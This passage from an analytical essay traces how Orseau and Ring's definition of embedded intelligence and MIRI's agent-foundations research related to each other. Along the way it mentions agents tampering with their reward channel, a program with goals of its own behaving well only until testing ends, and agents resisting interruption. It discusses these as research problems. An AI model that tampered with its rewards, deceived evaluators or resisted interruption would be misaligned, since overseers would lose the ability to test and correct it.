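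A "quantilizer" makes tampering less likely without requiring a perfect utility function. It takes a collection of plans that are mostly safe, ranks them by expected reward, and picks one at random from the top. Suppose one plan in 1,000 rewires the circuit. A robot that always chose the highest-ranked plan would rewire it every time. One that picks at random from the top 1%, or 10 plans in every 1,000, would do so at most 10% of the time. This protection may not last if the robot can edit its code, since a quantilizer has no particular reason to remain one.

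Ring and Orseau's concern about mortality is that the world might change an agent's code, or reward the agent for changing it. MIRI also worries about an agent that rewrites itself with good intentions and cannot check the result. In the 2011 equation, the agent works out what its new program would do in every possible future, which takes unlimited computation. The warehouse robot cannot do this for a successor more intelligent than itself. It has to trust the successor for general reasons, much as someone visiting a new city plans a route but not each step. The Löbian obstacle makes that trust hard to justify.

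The robot, or the company, might instead find the new program by testing many candidates. A candidate with goals of its own could behave well until the tests were over. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a simple problem in which a program should print 1 forever and printing a single 0 is a catastrophe. Some programs of length $L$ print 1 for a very long time before their first 0. An observer could be certain that a program will never print 0 only after watching it for longer than the slowest of these takes. That waiting time grows faster with $L$ than any computable function. The 2012 definition avoids the problem because a program's value includes everything it will ever do, but a company that estimated this value by testing would face it.

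### Formal targets and formal obstacles

Both accounts combine proofs with informal argument. Orseau and Ring describe theirs as "the first formal measure of intelligence for agents fully embedded within their environment", while Demski and Garrabrant call their text "an informal survey". The five-and-ten result and the result about waiting times both have proofs. MIRI's researchers also proved theorems about self-reference and reflective oracles, whereas Orseau and Ring support many of their conclusions only with informal arguments.

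MIRI's informality matters more in its discussion of AIXI itself. In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter were still trying to formalise what they call AIXI's "commonly asserted failures". The failure they proved applies to joint AIXI, not to the original agent.

Orseau and Ring formalise what a designer wants, while many of MIRI's theorems show why a natural way of getting it fails.

The 2012 definition is valuable even if nobody can calculate it, because for a given $\rho$ and utility function it determines whether one proposed program is better than another. MIRI's list has no comparable test for when a problem has been solved. Demski and Garrabrant even consider the possibility that there are no "correct" answers about what would happen if an agent acted differently. The 2012 definition also doesn't assume that a good program reasons about itself in any particular way. Evolution gives some support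 for this, since Demski and Garrabrant note that human brains evolved without any understanding of these puzzles.

MIRI's best reply is that nobody is in the designer's position. Orseau and Ring themselves say that programmers are part of the environment. Real programmers are much smaller than the world, don't know everything their beliefs imply, and are trying to build something that may become more capable than they are. To use the definition, they would have to solve the problem MIRI calls robust delegation. Evolution is also a worrying precedent, because it selected for reproduction and produced people who want many other things. A builder using the same kind of search could get a capable program without knowing what it was trying to do.

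Demski and Garrabrant hope to replace some of that search with understanding. They worry that people may build powerful systems while relying on concepts of agency that stop making sense once the agent is part of the world. They don't expect future AI systems to fail by taking the $5, and they leave open whether builders will need these insights.

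## How much did the two lines of work engage, and why not more?

People at MIRI and on LessWrong, the forum where many MIRI researchers write, had been discussing Orseau and Ring's work for years before *Embedded Agency* appeared, and two MIRI researchers had built a paper on it. Demski and Garrabrant nonetheless give it only two sentences in *Embedded Agency*, one to mention Orseau and Ring's definition and one to object to it.

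### A prize, two wiki entries and an interview

Orseau and Ring's first two papers won the $1,000 theory prize at AGI-11, the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence. According to AGI-11's *Prizes*, the organisers saw the papers as important steps in connecting the abstract theory with building such systems in practice. That assessment is generous, since neither paper includes an experiment. The organisers also gave travel money to promising students, including Tom Everitt of Stockholm University, who five years later was first author of the proof that realistic agents can safely modify themselves.

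LessWrong users shared news of the prize, linked to both papers and recommended a summary on Orseau's blog. The forum's wiki later added entries on the two main thought experiments, the delusion box and the Simpleton Gambit. Swimmer963 and AlexMennen (2013) wrote the first, and AlexMennen also worked on the second. The delusion box entry links to a message on SL4, an older mailing list, for Yudkowsky's earlier argument that AIXI would seize its reward channel. The message appears to date from January 2005, judging by the link's address. If so, Yudkowsky described the problem for reward-seekers six years before Ring and Orseau extended it to other agents.

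Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, interviewed Orseau in 2013. Orseau called giving up dualism "an obvious thing to do", and said that as far as he and Ring knew, nobody had done it before from their point of view. Muehlhauser asked about self-delusion, dualism, and whether AIXI offers a path to real systems. Neither brought up MIRI's own research on self-modifying agents, although Yudkowsky and Herreshoff circulated their draft on the Löbian obstacle that year.

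The two lines of work also had some people in common. Bill Hibbard, who had proposed model-based utility functions as an answer to the delusion box, listed both MIRI and the University of Wisconsin as affiliations in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*.

### Putting the programmer into the universe

The 2012 definition got a detailed technical response on LessWrong within months. Vanessa Kosoy, who had learned of the definition from another LessWrong writer, seems to have posted *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* by April 2013. Kosoy lists five problems with Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence and credits Orseau and Ring with solving two of them, the agent's unlimited computing power and its separation from the world.

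The other three problems remain. Legg and Hutter's measure defines utility by what the agent observes, which invites wireheading. Some utility functions are so easy to satisfy that a trivial agent scores best, as a stone or a well-placed eater can under the 2012 definition. Kosoy's last problem is that measuring intelligence under a universal prior looks hopeless, because some short programs take an enormous time to run and anyone measuring an agent would have to simulate them. Yet it must be possible to measure it with limited computing power, because natural selection produced intelligence.

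Kosoy also found that the 2012 framework "seems too general if we don't impose any constraints on ρ", and proposed a constraint. The designers begin with a rough model $D$ of how their part of the universe works. It might specify only that a certain computer follows its instructions, while the contents of its input register can change in any way. They then update the universal prior as if everything had behaved as $D$ predicts for a period of length $t$. The more confident they are in $D$, the larger they make $t$.

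This gives little weight to worlds in which the program never runs. But Kosoy soon gave up this approach because the right value of $t$ was hard to determine, and because an agent that discovered even a small violation of $D$ at an early time would have no reason left to trust its own mind.

The post's main idea is to treat the choice of the initial program as a decision by a designer inside the universe. This choice can then carry information about the universe, which different decision theories handle differently.

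Suppose a rich universe and a poor universe are equally likely. Programmers write program A nine times out of ten in the rich universe and one time out of ten in the poor one, and otherwise they write program B. B earns slightly more than A in both universes.

| | Utility in the rich universe | Utility in the poor universe | Evidential score | Causal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
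| Program B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Evidential decision theory treats the program as evidence about which universe it is in. A is evidence of the rich universe, so A scores higher even though B would do better in either universe. Causal decision theory evaluates each program as if a "divine intervention" had set it, whatever the programmers would have written. The program then carries no information about the universe, so B scores higher.

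The causal score also has a weakness. Suppose the universe contains a predictor that worked out what the program would do and then filled two boxes, putting more in the first if the program was going to leave the second alone. Changing the program by intervention doesn't change what is in the boxes, so the score favours a program that takes both, even though programs that take only the first box end up with more.

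Orseau and Ring's formula doesn't need to account for this choice as long as the world it describes begins with the initial program. The choice matters once $\rho$ also covers the people who write the program, as Orseau and Ring's remarks about programmers suggest it should.

Kosoy's own proposal is a version of updateless decision theory. It compares two predictions of utility made with the same limited computing time, one based only on the laws of the universe and the other based on those laws plus the program the designers chose. The extra information doesn't help if there is plenty of time, because the program can then be deduced from the laws, or if there is no time to use it. Kosoy picks the amount of time at which the information helps most, and calls a program maximally intelligent if it is the best one given that the universe is of the sort that produces it. The post left proving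 that such programs exist as future work.

Kosoy later became a research associate at MIRI. Filan (2022) introduces Kosoy in that role in *14*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, and discusses infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of how an agent can learn about a world that contains it. At least one researcher connected with MIRI therefore had Orseau and Ring's definition to work from when starting on this problem. It is harder to judge how much of that definition remains in the later theory.

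### Present in one paper, missing from the next

MIRI engaged most directly with the 2012 definition in a paper on self-reference by Fallenstein and Soares, which has "space-time embedded intelligence" in its title. In the abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New paper*, they call Orseau and Ring's model a better fit for the real world than the traditional one. The paper was published in the 2014 AGI conference proceedings, which Orseau edited with Ben Goertzel and Javier Snaider.

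That December, the same two researchers set out MIRI's technical research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) explains that they changed its title to distinguish it from a second agenda, and it reached a wider audience in a 2017 book. The agenda cites none of Orseau and Ring's four papers. Orseau's name appears in its reference list only because he co-edited the volume that contains Soares and Fallenstein's own paper on his model.

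Soares and Fallenstein had good reason to mention the 2012 definition. Their section on world-models starts from writing down a utility function and calculating the expected utility "if the agent were implemented". Orseau and Ring do roughly this. Soares and Fallenstein object that this is incomplete without the environments, weights and scores, which Soares also found unsettled in his report on world-models. They name Legg and Hutter's measure as a preliminary answer, and add that a better one would score what happens in the environment and not just what the agent observes. Orseau and Ring had already extended Legg's measure in that direction, since their utility function can depend on any part of the world.

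The two groups also describe their subjects in similar words. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to define the learning problem of an agent "embedded within and computed by its environment", which they call naturalized induction. Two years earlier, Orseau and Ring had described their subject as an intelligence that its environment computes and can modify. The agenda credits naturalized induction to a LessWrong post that Bensinger wrote in December 2013. This seems fair, because Bensinger asked how such an agent should form beliefs, and Orseau and Ring didn't ask that in their 2012 paper. It is odder that the agenda mentions Legg and Hutter's measure but not its embedded successor, which Soares and Fallenstein must have known about because they had just written a paper on it.

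*Embedded Agency* restored the reference to the 2012 definition, but Demski and Garrabrant don't cite the papers on self-modification, delusion or memory. On wireheading, they cite a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom and a 2016 paper, although the delusion box is older than both. They do cite Daniel Dewey's proposal for avoiding the problem, from the same 2011 conference as the delusion box. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, a blog version of one chapter, makes the same objection to the 2012 definition and credits the definition to Orseau alone. The LessWrong version was online by 10 November 2018, almost six years after the conference where Orseau and Ring presented their work.

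The two groups worked together more easily when they started from AIXI. Jan Leike, who wrote his dissertation at the Australian National University, where Hutter worked, joined Taylor and Fallenstein in 2016 to show that a computer can approximate a reflective oracle. The same year, Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of MIRI's paper on correctable agents, published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, about how to keep learning systems from resisting or seeking interruption.

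### Did they publish in different places?

The reference lists in MIRI's publications show that, in the early years, the two groups went to some of the same conferences and saw some of each other's papers.

| AGI conference | Orseau and Ring | MIRI's researchers and others they drew on |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, Mountain View | The papers on self-modification and delusion | Yudkowsky on the complexity of human values; Dewey on learning what to value |
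| 2012, Oxford | The papers on memory and on embedded intelligence | Demski on probabilities for logical statements |
| 2014, Quebec City | Orseau co-edits the proceedings | Fallenstein and Soares on self-reference |

Demski had a paper in the volume that published the definition of space-time embedded intelligence, and he later co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, which criticises that definition. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor published their work on reflective AIXI at the 2015 conference in the same series.

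The explanation fits later years better, when MIRI's discussion had moved largely online. The 2014 agenda cites two blog posts, while *Embedded Agency* cites about 25 blog and forum posts among its 63 references. Many of those posts depend on earlier posts and on terms outsiders would not know, such as "Vingean reflection" (trusting a successor whose actions one can't predict).

Even people on the forum had trouble with the vocabulary. A reader whose own work Kosoy had used admitted to putting off one of the later posts on intelligence metrics for days because it seemed so difficult. Another person, who was writing about embedded agents, had glanced at the papers on reflective oracles and classed them as game theory. Both were already interested, so outside researchers probably found the material even harder. But nobody from either group seems to have given vocabulary as the reason for the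 limited contact, and it cannot explain why Fallenstein and Soares left out a definition they understood well.

### Different questions

The best-documented explanation is that MIRI's researchers wanted something else, as Demski and Garrabrant's printed objection to the outside designer shows.

Incomputability would not have put them off the 2012 definition if they thought the definition explained the right thing. They compare themselves to a theorist arguing with a programmer who rejects an abstract model because nobody could run it. The theorist replies that the model is meant to help people understand something.

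Soares and Fallenstein had earlier used chess to illustrate their goal. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal method that searches the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what a practical chess program was approximating.

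By this standard the 2012 definition is half finished. Given $\rho$ and a utility function, it specifies which program to choose, much as Shannon's tree search specifies which move to make. But Shannon knew the rules of chess, and for an agent in the real world $\rho$ has to supply the rules. Soares's objection to taking $\rho$ as given could explain why he and Fallenstein left the definition out. They do not give this reason, but it fits what they wrote better than the alternatives.

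The two groups differed less in motive, since both were concerned with the safety of powerful AI. Demski and Garrabrant later presented the agenda's problems more as an intellectual puzzle, partly because readers kept looking for a direct link between each problem and a particular way AI might fail. If anything, that made their aims closer to those of a theorist like Orseau.

### Few theorems, and doubts about proofs

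Orseau remarked that the 2012 definition was not meant to make theorems easy. It is a plausible inference that this put other researchers off, because the 2014 agenda is limited to problems that are "concrete and admit immediate progress".

The work that researchers did take up fits this explanation. Everitt and colleagues, like Fallenstein and Soares, got their results by restricting or simplifying Orseau and Ring's models. Researchers in Hutter's tradition also took up MIRI's reflective oracles, which had already yielded theorems. The general 2012 definition attracted less work from either side, and even Wyeth and Hutter, who work in the tradition it came from, doubt its usefulness. Relations between the two groups therefore need not explain as much of MIRI's neglect of it.

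Orseau also had doubts about the kind of agent that MIRI was studying. In the interview, he praised the design of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but thought it was not formal enough for anyone to tell whether it works. He also disliked its dependence on a search for proofs. He compared it with Levin search, which looks for a program with a desired output by running many candidates. The Gödel machine instead has to search for a proof about each candidate, which Orseau thought would, very roughly, turn an exponential running time into a double-exponential one. For a problem of size 10, the number of steps might go from $2^{10}$, about a thousand, to $2^{2^{10}}$, a number with 309 digits.

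He suggested replacing general proofs with simulations of the future up to some horizon, and said this begins to look like an approximation of AIXI. He preferred agents that learn from experience, with some proof that they converge on good behaviour.

Fallenstein and Soares could have accepted all this, since they did not expect real systems to run on formal proofs either. But someone with Orseau's views had little reason to spend years on the Löbian obstacle, and his 2014 papers dealt with copying and identity instead. His doubts are documented, but we can only guess that they influenced his choice of subject.

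### Changes of job and policy

Orseau's move to Google DeepMind may have left him less time for embedded agents, but he kept working on neighbouring problems with researchers from both traditions. His 2016 paper with Armstrong was about agents that people need to interrupt. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, which he wrote in 2017 with Everitt, Victoria Krakovna, Hutter and Legg, was about agents whose reward is wrong, and Demski and Garrabrant cite it. By then he had largely stopped working on how to define an agent that the world computes, and he has not published a reason.

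MIRI announced in November 2018 that it would keep most new results private by default, too late to explain the earlier gaps. By then, six years had passed since the 2012 conference, and the agenda that left out Orseau and Ring was almost four years old. The policy may well have reduced contact afterwards, because outsiders can't build on results they never see, though *Embedded Agency* and Kosoy's later theory were still made public.

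### Working together on AIXI again

In 2025 Cole Wyeth and Hutter joined Leike and Taylor to complete the proof about reflective oracles that the 2016 paper had left unfinished. Leike and Taylor had co-written that paper, and Wyeth and Hutter had recently worked on AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter's paper on AIXI's failures discusses MIRI's reflective oracles and Orseau and Ring's definition within a page of each other, as earlier attempts at the same problem.

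They also call their subject, the most direct way of embedding AIXI, "seriously neglected in the literature". In this approach, AIXI predicts its own actions along with its observations. They set aside more drastic departures from AIXI, including Orseau and Ring's 2012 definition, so the remark about neglect does not refer to that work.

MIRI's researchers had developed reflective AIXI partly because they presumed this simple design fails. When Wyeth announced his and Hutter's paper on LessWrong in May 2025, he said he had looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent and had not found one. He invited others to extend the results and said this would need no "deep familiarity with agent foundations", MIRI's name for its agenda.
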